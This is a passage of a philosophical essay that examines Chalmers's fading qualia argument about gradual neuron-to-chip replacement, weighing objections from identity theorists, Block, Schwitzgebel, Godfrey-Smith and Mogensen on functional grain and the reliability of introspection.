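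*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* extends the replacement to the connections between replaced neurons. The external computer simulates these along with the neurons themselves, so the physical wiring gradually disappears. The argument targets integrated information theory, whose leading defenders, Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, hold that consciousness depends on how far the parts of a system physically constrain one another as a whole. They expect a digital computer to score very low on their measure even while it runs a perfect simulation of a brain, because each transistor responds to only a tiny part of the rest. If the replacement left the brain's physical feedback loops in place, it might not lower the score enough to test their view.

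### Two lists of powers

Separating two lists of powers makes the disagreement clearer, though neither Chalmers nor his critics frame it this way.

- **F** contains the powers a part needs if the whole system is to keep Dave's behavioural dispositions.
- **T** contains the powers a part needs if the system's states are to belong to the neural types that the identity theorist identifies with Dave's experiences.

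F depends partly on a part's neighbours, as the glutamate example shows. T depends on which neural types the identity theorist has in mind. Her dilemma works only if the following claim about the two lists is true:

*The linking claim: anything that has all the powers in F also has all the powers in T.*

If the linking claim is true, no chip can preserve Dave's behaviour without qualifying for the right neural type, and every functional isomorph of Dave is in the same neural states as Dave. The identity theorist and the defender of organizational invariance then agree, for different reasons, that these isomorphs have his experiences. They might still disagree about other systems, since organizational invariance applies only to isomorphs.

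Suppose the linking claim is false, so that the laws of nature allow a chip with F but without T. Robot, built from such chips, is a functional isomorph of Dave, but its states are not of his neural types. The identity theorist has to deny that Robot shares Dave's experiences, unless she follows Lewis in allowing that pain is a different state in other kinds of creature. If she concludes that Robot has no experience at all, the fading qualia argument applies in full to her view.

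The linking claim could be true by definition or by natural law. It is true by definition if every power in T is already in F. But then the neural type consists entirely of powers that matter to behaviour, and she has to answer the charge that her theory has become functionalism. It is true by natural law if T includes some powers outside F, but nothing can have F without those powers too. Cao's evidence about the chemistry of neurons, if it is strong enough, supports a linking claim that is true by natural law.

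Premise 4 of the dilemma skips this question, because it would be true only if F included every power the neuron has.

### Five powers and three replacement parts

Take one neuron in Dave's visual system, and consider five of its powers:

1. It responds in a certain way to the signals that reach it now.
2. It changes its later responses in the light of what has reached it before.
3. It builds up charge across a thin barrier as signals arrive, and releases the charge in a pulse.
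4. It uses glucose to keep itself in repair.
5. It takes up a dye that biologists use to stain neurons.

The first two powers plausibly belong to F, because without them Dave would sooner or later act differently. We will assume that the other three affect his behaviour only by helping to bring about the first two, so a part that did 1 and 2 another way would not need them.

The identity theorist has to say what belongs to T. Suppose she chooses 1 and 3, because she thinks seeing red for a moment consists in a certain pattern of electrical activity and doesn't require learning. We can then compare three replacement parts. The grown cell is a neuron from a dish. The fixed circuit is an analog device that stores and releases charge but can't adjust its own settings. The digital chip is the one Chalmers describes, far enough inside the silicon region that all its links are digital.

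| Power | In F? | In T? | Grown cell | Fixed circuit | Digital chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Responds to present signals | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. Changes later responses | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 3. Builds up and releases charge | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4. Uses glucose for repair | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 5. Takes up the dye | no | no | yes | no | no |

On the first horn of the dilemma, the grown cell has both F and T, so everyone expects a Robot made of such cells to be conscious.

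The fixed circuit has T but not F. A Robot made of fixed circuits might cheer at a basket but not know the score an hour later. It isn't a functional isomorph of Dave, so the fading qualia argument doesn't cover it, which is the second horn of the dilemma. This identity theorist should still expect it to see red, even though Chalmers's principle doesn't settle whether it does.

The digital chip has F but not T. Its transistors also hold charge, but that charge encodes digits and doesn't rise and fall with the voltage the neuron would have had. A Robot made of these chips is a functional isomorph of Dave, and this identity theorist has to say that it doesn't see red as he does. She and Chalmers therefore disagree about the same system, and she can't avoid the disagreement by taking either horn of the dilemma.

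The five powers can be combined in 32 ways. Eight of these combinations include both 1 and 2 and so preserve Dave's behaviour, but only one of the eight includes all five powers. Premise 4 wrongly excludes the other seven. Four of the eight lack power 3 and therefore lack T. To save the linking claim, she needs a law of nature that rules out all four, such as one that prevents anything from learning as a neuron does without building up charge as a neuron does.

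She could also revise T. If T contained only power 1, the digital chip would have it and the dispute with Chalmers would disappear, but people with flags could again satisfy the list. If T contained powers 1, 3 and 4, the dispute would remain, and the fixed circuit would also be excluded because it doesn't repair itself.

### The choice of grain

An identity theorist may object to the way the example sorts the powers. F contains those that matter to behaviour, and Chalmers uses behaviour to decide how finely to describe Dave and Robot when he says that they have the same organization. But if experience is a neural state, the important details are those that make it that neural state, whether or not they affect behaviour. On this objection, his description omits what the identity theorist cares about, and he then says that nothing important has changed.

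The reply is that choosing which of a neuron's powers the chip keeps only sets up the case. An experimenter who matches two pills for size, colour and taste hasn't assumed that they will have the same effect on the patient. Likewise, an identity theorist can say without contradiction that Robot is a functional isomorph of Dave and feels nothing.

The behavioural grain also makes Chalmers's task harder. With a finer grain, fewer systems would count as Dave's isomorphs, so the principle of organizational invariance would be weaker. If the grain were fine enough to include every molecule, the principle would imply only that physical duplicates have the same experiences, which the identity theorist already believes.

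This defends the definition, but not everything Chalmers says about grain. In the dancing qualia argument, he points out that the molecules in a brain change constantly while their functional role stays the same. If experience depended on such details, he says, our experiences might be changing all the time without our noticing. He concludes that the functional level is the only place to draw a principled line between changes that could affect experience and changes that couldn't.

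An identity theorist can draw the line at T instead. When one molecule in a membrane replaces another, the cell still builds up and releases charge, but when a calculating chip replaces the cell, nothing does. That is a principled difference if experience is a certain kind of electrical activity. Calling the functional line the only principled one assumes that she has no such theory, so this remark does beg the question against her. But it isn't one of the seven steps, and the fading qualia argument doesn't need it. Whether matching Joe's behaviour also settles what he judges about his experience is a separate worry that belongs to the dispute over the introspection premise.

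A different objection is that no precise grain exists. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, argues that functional similarity is always a matter of degree, and that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in other hardware doesn't really make sense. In his simplest example, a process takes a millisecond longer in Robot than in Dave, so the two differ slightly in how they work, and probably in how they behave. The definition of functional organization misses this difference because it refers to successive steps without specifying how long each one lasts. He expects small differences to build up as chips replace neurons, and sees no reason to think experience would stay the same as they accumulate.

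Godfrey-Smith reports that Chalmers answered with a passage from his book *The Conscious Mind*, which says that a close approximation is as good as the real thing. Neurons are noisy, so the same input produces a range of outputs. A chip only has to produce an output within that range, because the neuron could have produced the same one.

This answer is incomplete if it considers only one neuron at a time. Suppose a signal passes through a chain of 100 neurons, and each neuron's delay varies at random with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond. If the variations are independent, they partly cancel, and the delay along the whole chain has a standard deviation of only 10 milliseconds. If we replace each neuron with a chip that is always half a millisecond late, every chip is well within its neuron's range, but the signal arrives 50 milliseconds late, which is five standard deviations for the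 chain. Godfrey-Smith makes a similar point about change over time. Neurons alter themselves as they work, so small departures can compound in ways that we would miss by comparing single operations.

To fix this, the chip should match the neuron's average delay and the spread around it, and it should change with use as the neuron would. Chalmers can include both requirements in F, since both affect behaviour over time. Cao's question is then whether biology and engineering would allow anyone to build such a chip.

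Any small differences that still remain would help the critic much less than they seem to. Joe's behaviour might differ from Dave's by a few milliseconds here and there, but he would still say that the uniforms are bright red. If his experience has meanwhile faded to a tepid pink, he is still wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers contrasts Joe with someone falling asleep, whose experience and alertness fade together. Small timing differences would make Joe like the sleeper only if they grew until he no longer talked and acted like a man at a noisy game.

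### Naming what the chip lacks

If the digital chip lacks something that experience requires, it is reasonable to ask what. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) argue that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulated brain must identify a structure that it lacks and explain why consciousness requires that structure. Calling it a simulation, or saying that it is made of silicon, isn't enough. They hold that if consciousness is a matter of computation, it depends on the structure that a system has through its own causal organization, not on how an observer describes it.

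They don't think that matching behaviour is sufficient, and they use a small example to show why. A device has two internal variables, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1, and it receives an input u at every step:

x(t+1) = y(t)

y(t+1) = 1 if x(t) and u(t) differ, and 0 if they are the same

The output is x. If both variables start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 1, the outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0. A lookup table that stored the correct output for every series of inputs would behave the same way. But if someone sets y to 0 in the device after the first step, the outputs become 0, 0, 0, 0. Nobody can do this to the table, because no part of it plays the role of y. Kanai and Ma conclude that two systems have the same organization only if their internal parts also respond alike when someone interferes with them.

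Robot does well by this standard because it has a chip for each neuron. If a surgeon silenced one chip, the rest of the system would react as Dave's brain would to losing the corresponding neuron. The match may fail below the level of whole neurons. A drug that blocks a single ion channel changes how a neuron responds, and the digital chip may have no part that corresponds to that channel. So whether Robot and Dave have the same organization again depends on the grain. Kanai and Ma reject a grain so fine that only a physical duplicate would pass, but acknowledge that a system can have several suitable grains and that they have no rule for choosing among them.

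They also prove a conditional result. If a conscious property depends only on a system's intrinsic causal and computational organization, then any system with the same organization has the same conscious property. Kanai and Ma say openly that this follows almost immediately from their definitions, and that they haven't shown the condition to be true. They extend it to approximate matches by assuming that there is some number K such that

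difference in experience ≤ K × difference in organization

On this assumption, a Robot that differed only slightly from Dave in organization would differ only slightly in experience. But an identity theorist who thinks that T includes powers outside the argument's notion of organization rejects the assumption. Because the result depends on that assumption, it doesn't beg the question against her, but it doesn't threaten her view either.

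Their demand is more useful than their theorem, and critics have offered several candidates for what Robot lacks. Tononi and Koch name the physical integration that digital hardware destroys. Godfrey-Smith reports Ned Block's suggestion that consciousness may depend on how nervous systems continually switch between electrical and chemical processing. An electrical pulse runs along a neuron, a chemical crosses to the next one, and another pulse begins. Chalmers's first chip still takes part in this switching at its surface, but the second replacement creates the first digital link, which removes one chemical stage. By the end of the series, none are left.

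*Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a summary of one of Block's papers, describes his later, more general distinction between computational roles and the "subcomputational" biological processes that fill them. He thinks these processes might be necessary for consciousness, which comes close to saying that T includes powers outside F. He admits that an opponent could describe the processes as computations too, but answers that at some lower level we reach something that isn't computational. That may be right, but it doesn't establish at which level the processes begin to matter to experience.

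Godfrey-Smith has a candidate with some experimental support. He thinks experience depends on signals between individual cells combined with large-scale electrical rhythms, which arise partly from ion movements too weak to make a cell fire. In one experiment he describes, fruit flies saw a large and a small object flickering at different rates. Their brain activity normally matched the large object's flicker more closely. The experimenters then associated the small object with reward by using light to activate a reward circuit in the flies' brains. The flies became more likely to attend to the small object, and a brain rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second synchronised with its flicker. Godfrey-Smith allows that an artificial system without living tissue might have experience if it had suitable hardware.

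The experiment connects the rhythm with attention, but attention affects behaviour. If the rhythm helps to direct a fly's attention, its effects on processing belong to F, and a chip that lacked them would not be functionally equivalent to the neuron. To challenge Chalmers, the critic must also claim that the electrical rhythm matters to experience apart from its effects on what the system does. The experiment can't support this claim, because in a fly the rhythm and its effects always occur together.

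The same difficulty faces any proposed power that is in T but not in F. Experimenters find out which brain processes go with conscious experience from what people report and what animals do. A system that had F without the proposed power would report and do the same things as one that had both, so no report could show that the power was missing from Joe's experience. This is a serious obstacle for an identity theorist who wants evidence for her list, and an equally serious one for someone who claims that F is enough, because the reports would be the same whichever of them was right. Chalmers says that there is no point in performing his own switching experiment, because we already know that the subject will report no change.

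So it is fair to ask the critic to name the missing structure if her only objection is that the chip is made of silicon. Once she has named a structure, it may be too much to ask her to explain why consciousness requires it. Chemists have evidence that water is H2O, but they don't explain why water had to be H2O and not something else. An identity theorist can treat pain and its neural type the same way. She still needs evidence that they are identical, and that evidence would be hardest to find in the case of the digital chip.

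### A cruder argument

Many critics of neural replacement have a simpler argument in mind than the one Chalmers gives. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, set it out in order to reject it:

1. A functionally identical chip replaces one neuron. The change is negligible, so the person's consciousness stays the same.
2. Chips replace the other neurons in the same way, one at a time.
3. Function stayed the same at every step, so the final silicon brain is conscious too.

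This argument does beg the question. Its third step assumes that neighbouring systems with the same function have the same consciousness. That is the principle of organizational invariance applied to one pair of systems at a time, and repeating it along the series only extends the principle to Dave and Robot. Someone who thinks that experience depends on T has no reason to accept this assumption for even one neuron if the chip lacks T.

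Calling each change "negligible" doesn't help the argument, because negligible changes can add up. If each replacement dimmed Dave's experience by one part in a hundred billion, nobody would call the change noticeable, but after a hundred billion replacements his experience would be gone. The first step treats a change too small to matter as no change at all, which is the reasoning in the puzzle of the heap. Block, as Godfrey-Smith reports him, objects that even if the new hardware made no difference to behaviour, it would beg the question to say this shows that experience can't change, and his objection succeeds against the cruder argument.

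Bekkers and Ciaunica reject it on idealist grounds. They hold that experience is fundamental and that a living, self-producing body is what an individual subject looks like from outside. In their view, the chip copies the neuron's role but not its nature as part of a living thing. They predict that gradual replacement would cause depersonalization, in which the person's thoughts would come to feel mechanical and foreign until experience ended, while the behaviour carried on perfectly. As partial support, they cite people with artificial limbs, one of whom described the device as like "fitting a dead thing to your live body".

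The limbs are a poor comparison, because an ordinary artificial limb doesn't send the brain the signals that a living one did. The wearer's function has changed, and she can say so. Bekkers and Ciaunica also say that a subject whose behaviour and reports stayed the same after complete replacement would be evidence against their view. But reports are behaviour, so if the chips preserve behaviour perfectly, as Bekkers and Ciaunica suppose, the subject will report that nothing has changed whether or not he feels anything. They have to either drop the assumption that behaviour is preserved or stop treating unchanged behaviour and reports as evidence against their view.

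Chalmers uses the same series of systems but allows that each replacement might take away a little of Dave's experience. He objects to what Joe would then be like, but sameness of function isn't enough to support that objection. He needs the introspection premise to argue from Joe's case that Robot is conscious.

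## The half-replaced person and the premise about introspection

Chalmers's argument now depends on the introspection premise, that a conscious, rational, unimpaired subject is not massively wrong about its own experience. Some philosophers have proposed that Joe's experience would never fade, but if it did, he would be an exception to the premise, because he would still judge it to be as vivid as Dave's.

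### Could Joe know and be unable to say so?

Searle suggests a way to accept fading without accepting that Joe is mistaken. In his version, the patient realizes that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice telling the doctors that he sees a red object. His beliefs about his experience are true, but they have no effect on what he says.

Chalmers replies that Joe's brain has no room for these beliefs. Joe's remaining neurons are doing what they did in Dave, where they supported thoughts such as "Nice basketball game". If Joe is now thinking that he is trapped in a horror film, nothing in his neurons corresponds to that thought, and Searle is unlikely to say that the chips are thinking it. An identity theorist should side with Chalmers on this point because, unlike someone who believes in an immaterial mind, she can't accept a thought that corresponds to nothing in the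 brain.

The identity theorist might instead deny that Joe judges anything about his experience. If she identifies judgments with neural states, she could reject Chalmers's functional account of judgment and say that nothing chips do counts as a judgment. But surgeons could replace Joe's visual areas first and leave the areas involved in judgment until last. His judgments about his experience would then be neural states of the same kind as Dave's, and they would still be wrong.

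### Chalmers's grounds

Chalmers draws the premise from known cases. In all of them, he says, conscious beings can generally form accurate judgments about their experiences when they are not distracted or irrational. He means only beings with the concepts to make such judgments, so a dog is not a counterexample. Neither is a small mistake, such as failing to notice that one shade of maroon has replaced another.

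Chalmers adds that where experience is poorer, abilities are usually poorer too. A dog's experience of colour is less rich than ours, and dogs can't tell as many colours apart. Joe's experience, by contrast, would have become poorer while all his abilities stayed the same. Chalmers thinks this would be a strong dissociation between consciousness and cognition, and he sees little reason to believe that it would happen.

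His second reason is that Joe's rational processes work as well as Dave's. When people misjudge their experiences, we look for an explanation such as distraction or mental illness. Joe is attentive and sensible in conversation and draws the same inferences as Dave, so none of the usual explanations applies. Chalmers finds Robot's case less troubling because, he says, there is in a sense nobody there to be wrong if a system has no experience at all.

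Chalmers needs the premise to be empirical because he grants that fading is logically possible. If fading can't happen in our world, that is a contingent fact, and Adam Pautz has pointed out that it would be odd to establish such a fact by reflection alone. So it isn't enough that Joe strikes us as absurd, and the argument depends heavily on how good the evidence from known cases is.

Blindness denial seems to be evidence against the premise. Patients with this condition can't see but insist that they can. Chalmers accepts that they believe they are having visual experiences when they probably have none. He answers that they are not fully rational, because their ways of forming beliefs have broken down. He adds that someone in that state might equally believe that he is Napoleon. The patients also confabulate, sincerely making things up to fill gaps, whereas Joe does not. Chalmers therefore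 claims only that no rational system with unimpaired cognitive mechanisms could be massively wrong about its own experiences.

We can often detect the impairment without first deciding what the patient experiences, so this restriction isn't just a device to save the premise. Ned Block describes a related condition in which patients don't recognize that one side of their body is paralysed. They claim to be moving an arm that they can see is still, and they fall over when they try to walk.

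However, we notice such errors when what a patient says conflicts with what he can do. A blind man who says he can see, for example, will fail to describe the object in front of him. If someone's experience faded while his reports and abilities stayed the same, a doctor would have no reason to record the case. So the fact that every recorded error comes with a visible malfunction is only weak evidence that no error could occur without one.

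### Two meanings of "unimpaired"

In a 2023 book, Block denies that Joe is free of pathology. In a normal person, one role of an experience of pink is to enable the person to judge that they are seeing something pink. Joe experiences pink but judges that he is seeing bright red, so his introspection has failed. In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel agrees with Block that Joe's condition is one of those that make introspection unreliable.

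Block's objection depends on an ambiguity in the word "unimpaired":

- In the *organizational* sense, a subject is unimpaired if the parts of its brain affect one another as they would in a healthy person.
- In the *experiential* sense, a subject is unimpaired only if its experiences go with the judgments that normally accompany them.

If we use the experiential sense, the introspection premise is almost trivial, because a subject whose judgments fit its experiences is not massively wrong about them. But if Joe's experience has faded, he is impaired in this sense, so the premise doesn't apply to him.

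In the organizational sense, Joe is unimpaired by stipulation, because he is a functional isomorph of Dave. The premise is then the substantial claim that no conscious subject organized like a healthy person could be massively wrong about its experience, and Chalmers needs this version.

Block argues that Chalmers begs the question by relying on the organizational sense of "unimpaired", because the only apparent reason to prefer that sense is functionalism itself. That doesn't follow, because Chalmers can use the word in whichever sense he likes, as long as he uses it consistently and gives evidence for the premise in that sense. An identity theorist can understand the organizational sense and agree that Joe meets it, but still ask why a subject that meets it should be right about its experience.

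But Block's charge does succeed against one reply to the identity theorist. A defender of the premise might say that whether introspection works depends only on organization, because experience depends only on organization. That reason is the principle of organizational invariance, which Chalmers is trying to establish. Chalmers doesn't argue this way, but when he says that Joe's mechanisms work as well as Dave's and stops there, he leaves the identity theorist's question unanswered.

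Block also considers a version that replaces the general idea of pathology with a list of the conditions known to make introspection unreliable, such as distraction and self-deception. He says that leaving Joe's condition off the list would again beg the question. This charge seems unfair if the list includes only conditions that people have observed, because nobody has observed Joe's. But such a list only records what we have found so far, and it would have omitted patients' denial of their own paralysis before doctors described it.

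Block thinks we need to know the mechanisms by which experience leads to judgment before we can say what counts as a failure of them, and that we can't learn this by reflection. He also has a reason to expect that they could fail while reasoning stayed intact. He argues from experimental work that perception and cognition are fundamentally different kinds of process. If so, the link between them could break without damaging the mechanisms of reasoning and decision. This supports the possibility of a rational subject who misjudges its experience, but it doesn't show that replacing neurons with working chips would produce one.

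### Schneider's chip test

In 2019, the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed using gradual replacement as an actual test of whether silicon supports consciousness. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) describe the procedure in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*. Surgeons suppress activity in a small region of your brain and let a chip do that region's work. You then introspect and tell them whether any part of your experience has gone. If it has, they stop; otherwise, they go on to the next region. If they replace your whole brain and you never detect a loss, you conclude that the chips support consciousness. Detecting a loss would be less informative, since the surgeons might have connected a good chip badly.

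Schneider thinks we need a test because silicon might process information as well as a brain does without supporting experience. She notes that carbon and silicon differ chemically in ways that matter to life, and that people do many complicated things unconsciously, including much of driving a familiar car. She therefore doesn't trust an all-silicon person's claim to be conscious. But she trusts the person's judgments during the replacement, when each step changes only a small part of the brain.

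Udell and Schwitzgebel object that the test has an audience problem. People who already trust the all-silicon person's reports don't need it, and people who distrust them have no good reason to trust the reports of someone whose brain is half or nearly all silicon. Replacing the neurons slowly doesn't help, because it is sometimes easier to fall into an error gradually.

Holding that genuine introspection can never be mistaken doesn't help either. A sceptic who believes this will say that the all-silicon person isn't really introspecting, only producing the same words by another process. She will then ask whether the part-silicon person is really introspecting.

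Udell and Schwitzgebel illustrate the problem with a deliberately simple model of introspection. Suppose the brain has an introspection module that detects experiences by querying other regions, including region B, whose activity normally gives rise to the feeling of thirst. Surgeons have replaced region B with a chip that does the same job but supports no experience.

1. The module sends its query to region B.
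2. The chip sends back the signal that the neurons would have sent.
3. The module receives its usual evidence of thirst, so the person sincerely judges that she feels thirsty.

Real introspection is surely more complicated, but Udell and Schwitzgebel think something similar will be true on any realistic account of it, because good chips send the rest of the brain the signals it would normally have received. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, had already used this point against the dancing qualia argument. He wrote that if the signal to the front of the brain is the same, it isn't at all absurd to suppose that introspection would miss a real difference in experience.

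The test would still be useful for finding chips that function badly, since a bad chip would send the wrong signals and the person might notice. But a perfect chip guarantees a report that nothing has changed. In terms of probability, with "report" standing for Joe's statement that his experience is vivid:

P(report | his experience is vivid) = P(report | his experience has faded) = 1

By Bayes's theorem, evidence that is equally probable on two hypotheses does not change the odds between them. Joe would describe the bright red uniforms in the same way whether his experience had faded or was still vivid. So if we thought it twice as likely to have faded as to be vivid, we should still think so after hearing his description.

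### From the test to Chalmers's argument

Schwitzgebel applies the audience problem to the fading qualia argument. He takes the argument's intended audience to be someone neutral about whether Robot is conscious. Robot describes vivid experiences just as Dave does, so this person can't already trust Robot's descriptions. The system just before Robot in the series differs from it by a single neuron, so it would be awkward to trust that system's descriptions but not Robot's.

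We trust Dave at one end of the series and don't trust Robot at the other. According to Schwitzgebel, we could equally well extend our trust from Dave down the series or our distrust from Robot back up it, and he sees no clear reason to prefer the first. But Chalmers needs us to trust the systems in the middle, wherever the fading is supposed to happen.

Part of this objection does not apply to Chalmers's argument, which doesn't assume that Joe's reports are true. Chalmers tells us in advance what Joe will say, and then asks whether a conscious subject could plausibly be so wrong. He also has a principled reason for treating Joe differently from Robot. The introspection premise is only about conscious subjects, and on the assumption Chalmers is trying to refute, Joe has some experience and Robot has none.

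That reason is weaker near the end of the series. According to the premise, a system with only a few neurons left and the last trace of experience can't be massively wrong about what it feels. After a few more replacements, it has become Robot, and everything it says about its experience is false or isn't really about experience. Someone who thinks this is possible for Robot could reasonably suspect that accuracy declines along with experience, rather than lasting until the last trace is gone.

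Schwitzgebel's stronger point is that Joe's mistake would have a simple explanation. If silicon doesn't support experience, the module story leads us to expect the mistake, which Chalmers presents as a bizarre breakdown in a healthy mind. Schwitzgebel compares it to looking at a red tree through a device that turns its red light green. Your eyes work perfectly, and you judge that the tree is green because you are receiving the light a green tree would have sent.

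The comparison with a tree is limited, because Joe's experience is his own, and many philosophers think we are aware of our experiences more directly than of things outside us. On some accounts, a judgment about an experience contains that experience as a part. Someone who holds such a view could say that no device can come between Joe and his own experience. But they would then have to show that a part-silicon system forms judgments of that sort, and producing the right words isn't enough to show that it does.

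### Evidence from one kind of brain

Everyone whose judgments support Chalmers's generalization has had a brain made of living neurons. The evidence therefore fits two versions of the introspection premise:

- *The general version:* no conscious, rational subject organized like a healthy person is massively wrong about its own experience.
- *The narrow version:* no such subject is massively wrong about its own experience if its brain is made of neurons.

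Chalmers needs the general version to reach a conclusion about Joe. But an identity theorist can accept only the narrow version and still agree with Chalmers about every human who has ever lived.

Block makes a similar point using a theory he doesn't take seriously. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose have proposed that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, the tiny tubes that help cells keep their shape. On their theory, microtubule activity causes our reports, which are generally accurate. If Joe's chips contain no microtubules, his reports have a different cause, and Hameroff and Penrose can say that this is why his reports are inaccurate. Joe's errors would not count against their account of human consciousness.

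Chalmers could fairly reply that all inductive reasoning goes beyond the cases observed. If a drug has worked on thousands of patients in Leeds, a doctor may expect it to work in York, although none of the patients came from there. We normally generalize to a new case unless we have some reason to think that its difference from the earlier ones matters.

The identity theorist has a reason to think the generalization stops at neurons. On her theory, when Dave judges that he is seeing red, the judgment is correct because he is in a certain neural state, and that state also helps to cause the judgment. In Joe, a chip causes the same judgment without being in that state. So Joe differs from the people we have observed in what makes their judgments accurate. Someone who has no theory of consciousness and just feels uneasy about silicon is less able to explain why the generalization should stop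 there.

### Defending the premise

A defender of Chalmers may suspect that this objection could be made to any valid argument, even though valid arguments change minds, often by showing people that their beliefs are inconsistent. Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident in the general version of the premise but 50 per cent confident that silicon supports no experience. She accepts that the replacement series is possible, and thinks that if silicon supports no experience, there is a 5 per cent chance that experience would stop suddenly instead of fading. The probability that silicon supports no experience and that Joe's experience fades is 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5 per cent. The premise would be false in that case, so she can't consistently be more than 52.5 per cent confident in it.

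Chalmers shows that she has to change something, but she doesn't have to become more confident that silicon supports experience. Her evidence supports the narrow version just as well as the general one, so she can keep her 95 per cent confidence in the narrow version and become less confident in the general one without giving up any observation.

The defence also fails to explain Schwitzgebel's objection. He is inclined to accept Chalmers's conclusion, so he isn't rejecting the introspection premise to avoid the view that a silicon system could be conscious. He has argued for a similar conclusion on the grounds that the universe probably contains many behaviourally sophisticated species with very different structures, and that it would be surprising luck if humans were among the few made of the right material for consciousness.

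A better defence is that the premise is an inductive claim and doesn't restate the conclusion. It doesn't mention silicon, and someone could believe it without having thought about robots. Evidence from human beings also gives it some support. Suppose that, before looking at any evidence, someone gives a 30 per cent probability to the general version, 30 per cent to the view that only the narrow version is true, and 40 per cent to the view that introspection is often massively wrong even in healthy human beings. If the evidence rules out the last view, the probability of each of the others rises to 50 per cent.

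The evidence has therefore raised her confidence in the general version from 30 to 50 per cent, and she didn't have to assume anything about Robot. (Schwitzgebel would question even this, since he has argued elsewhere that human introspection is highly unreliable, but his objection to Chalmers doesn't depend on that claim.) However, the dispute about Joe is over which of the two versions is true, and she is still equally confident in both.

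Chalmers can defend the general version by appealing to simplicity, since a generalization with no exception for silicon is simpler than one with such an exception. Schwitzgebel grants that regarding Dave, Joe and Robot as all conscious and all accurate would be more elegant, but he notes that the argument's audience is people who suspect that nature is inelegant in just this respect. The identity theorist can add that her theory already implies the exception, so it isn't arbitrary. Simplicity still gives her some reason to prefer the general version, but she has to weigh it against whatever evidence she has for her theory.

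Chalmers also raises a sceptical challenge in discussing dancing qualia. We ordinarily assume that we could notice a significant change in our experiences. He says that if we drop this principle for the person with silicon circuits, we can no longer use it against scepticism about ourselves. The same worry arises for Joe. If a sensible, attentive person could be wrong about nearly everything he feels, it is unclear how you could know that your own experience isn't a tepid pink.

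The identity theorist can answer that the narrow version is enough to protect her, because she has good evidence that her brain is made of neurons and that no surgeon has been replacing them. Similarly, a mercury thermometer fails below about minus 39 degrees Celsius, where mercury freezes, but that is no reason to doubt its reading in a kitchen.

This answer raises a difficulty. We know where mercury freezes because we can measure temperature in other ways, but we have no way to measure experience apart from introspection. The identity theorist's theory rests largely on people's reports, and she uses it to say when those reports become unreliable. There is nothing wrong with that in principle, but she must be able to say how much a cell could differ from an ordinary neuron before its owner's introspection began to fail. If she can't, she may have to worry about whether introspection is reliable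 in unusual human brains as well as silicon ones.

Both sides also appeal to the possibility that the world came into existence only moments ago, with false evidence of a past. Chalmers says we should take dancing qualia no more seriously than this possibility. Block uses it to show that a case can be absurd without being impossible. If he texts himself that he has run out of milk, the message is evidence that he used to have some, but that evidence would be misleading if the world had just begun.

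Block's use of the example doesn't undermine Chalmers's argument, because Chalmers claims only that massive error is implausible. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's 2010 post made the same point in Chalmers's defence. We are right to believe that the world is old, although we can't prove it. But the identity theorist has a theory that predicts Joe's mistake, whereas no well-supported theory predicts a world a few seconds old. If she has good evidence for her theory, she can find Joe's mistake much less implausible than a newly created world.

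### Whether the premise begs the question

The introspection premise is about how accurately conscious subjects introspect. It implies nothing about Robot until we combine it with the replacement series and the claim that experience wouldn't stop suddenly. So it doesn't beg the question in the simpler way, by restating the conclusion.

Whether the premise is question-begging in the sense that depends on the audience is harder to judge. The identity theorist has reasons to accept the premise that are independent of the conclusion, because the human evidence gives the general version some support and its simplicity gives it a little more. So the premise doesn't beg the question against her. But these reasons are weak where she and Chalmers disagree, because the human evidence supports the narrow version equally well and her theory explains why Joe would be an exception to the general one.

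Block's charge is correct if someone defends the premise by saying that Joe must be a reliable judge of his experience because he is organized like Dave. The identity theorist has no reason to accept that inference unless she already accepts that experience follows organization. Chalmers can avoid the charge by relying on the human evidence instead, but this leaves him with only a modest argument. To strengthen it, he would need evidence favouring the general version over the narrow one. That evidence would have to be about how experience leads to judgment, and Joe's reports could not provide it.

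## A bronze statue turned to gold and the borderline brain

A bronze statue of Aristotle stands on a pedestal at the Lyceum, his school in Athens. His admirers replace the bronze with gold, one imperceptibly small piece at a time, without changing the statue's shape, until no bronze remains. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether there is still a bronze on the pedestal, meaning that neither "yes" nor "no" is correct. But it is never indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Plato. The statue always has Aristotle's shape, so if it is a bronze of anyone, it is a bronze of Aristotle.

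Mogensen uses this analogy to defend biological theories of consciousness against the fading qualia argument. He grants the whole replacement series for the sake of argument and doesn't challenge the introspection premise. He attacks step 3, the claim that if Dave is conscious and Robot isn't, experience must either stop suddenly or fade. The statue undergoes neither kind of change. No single piece of gold stops it from being a bronze, and it doesn't turn into a bronze of someone who looks less and less like Aristotle.

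### From the statue to Joe

He defends the theory that consciousness is essentially a certain organization of neural tissue. There is evidence that conscious experience in humans involves synchronized activity across distant groups of neurons, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls "a coherent brain-scale assembly". But Dehaene sees no reason why a simulation of the right architecture couldn't be conscious. The requirement that the assembly consist of neurons comes from the biological theory rather than from Dehaene's evidence.

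Let E be Dave's whole experience of the basketball game, and let N be his brain-wide pattern of activity at the time. The reply is as follows.

1. E is N, and any experience clearly different from E is a clearly different pattern of brain activity.
2. The chips preserve the overall pattern of activity, so no other pattern ever takes its place.
3. N is a pattern of *brain* activity, and there is no exact proportion of the active matter that has to be neural for something to count as brain activity.
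4. Midway through the series, it is therefore indeterminate whether N is present, and so whether E is.
5. It is determinate that no other pattern of the right kind is present, so it is determinate that Joe has no other experience, such as a dimmer one.

Chalmers imagined Joe seeing a tepid pink. On this theory, seeing tepid pink would be the pattern that Dave's brain goes into when he looks at something tepid pink. Joe's mixture of neurons and chips is instead in the pattern that goes with bright red, and the only doubt is whether that pattern still counts as brain activity.

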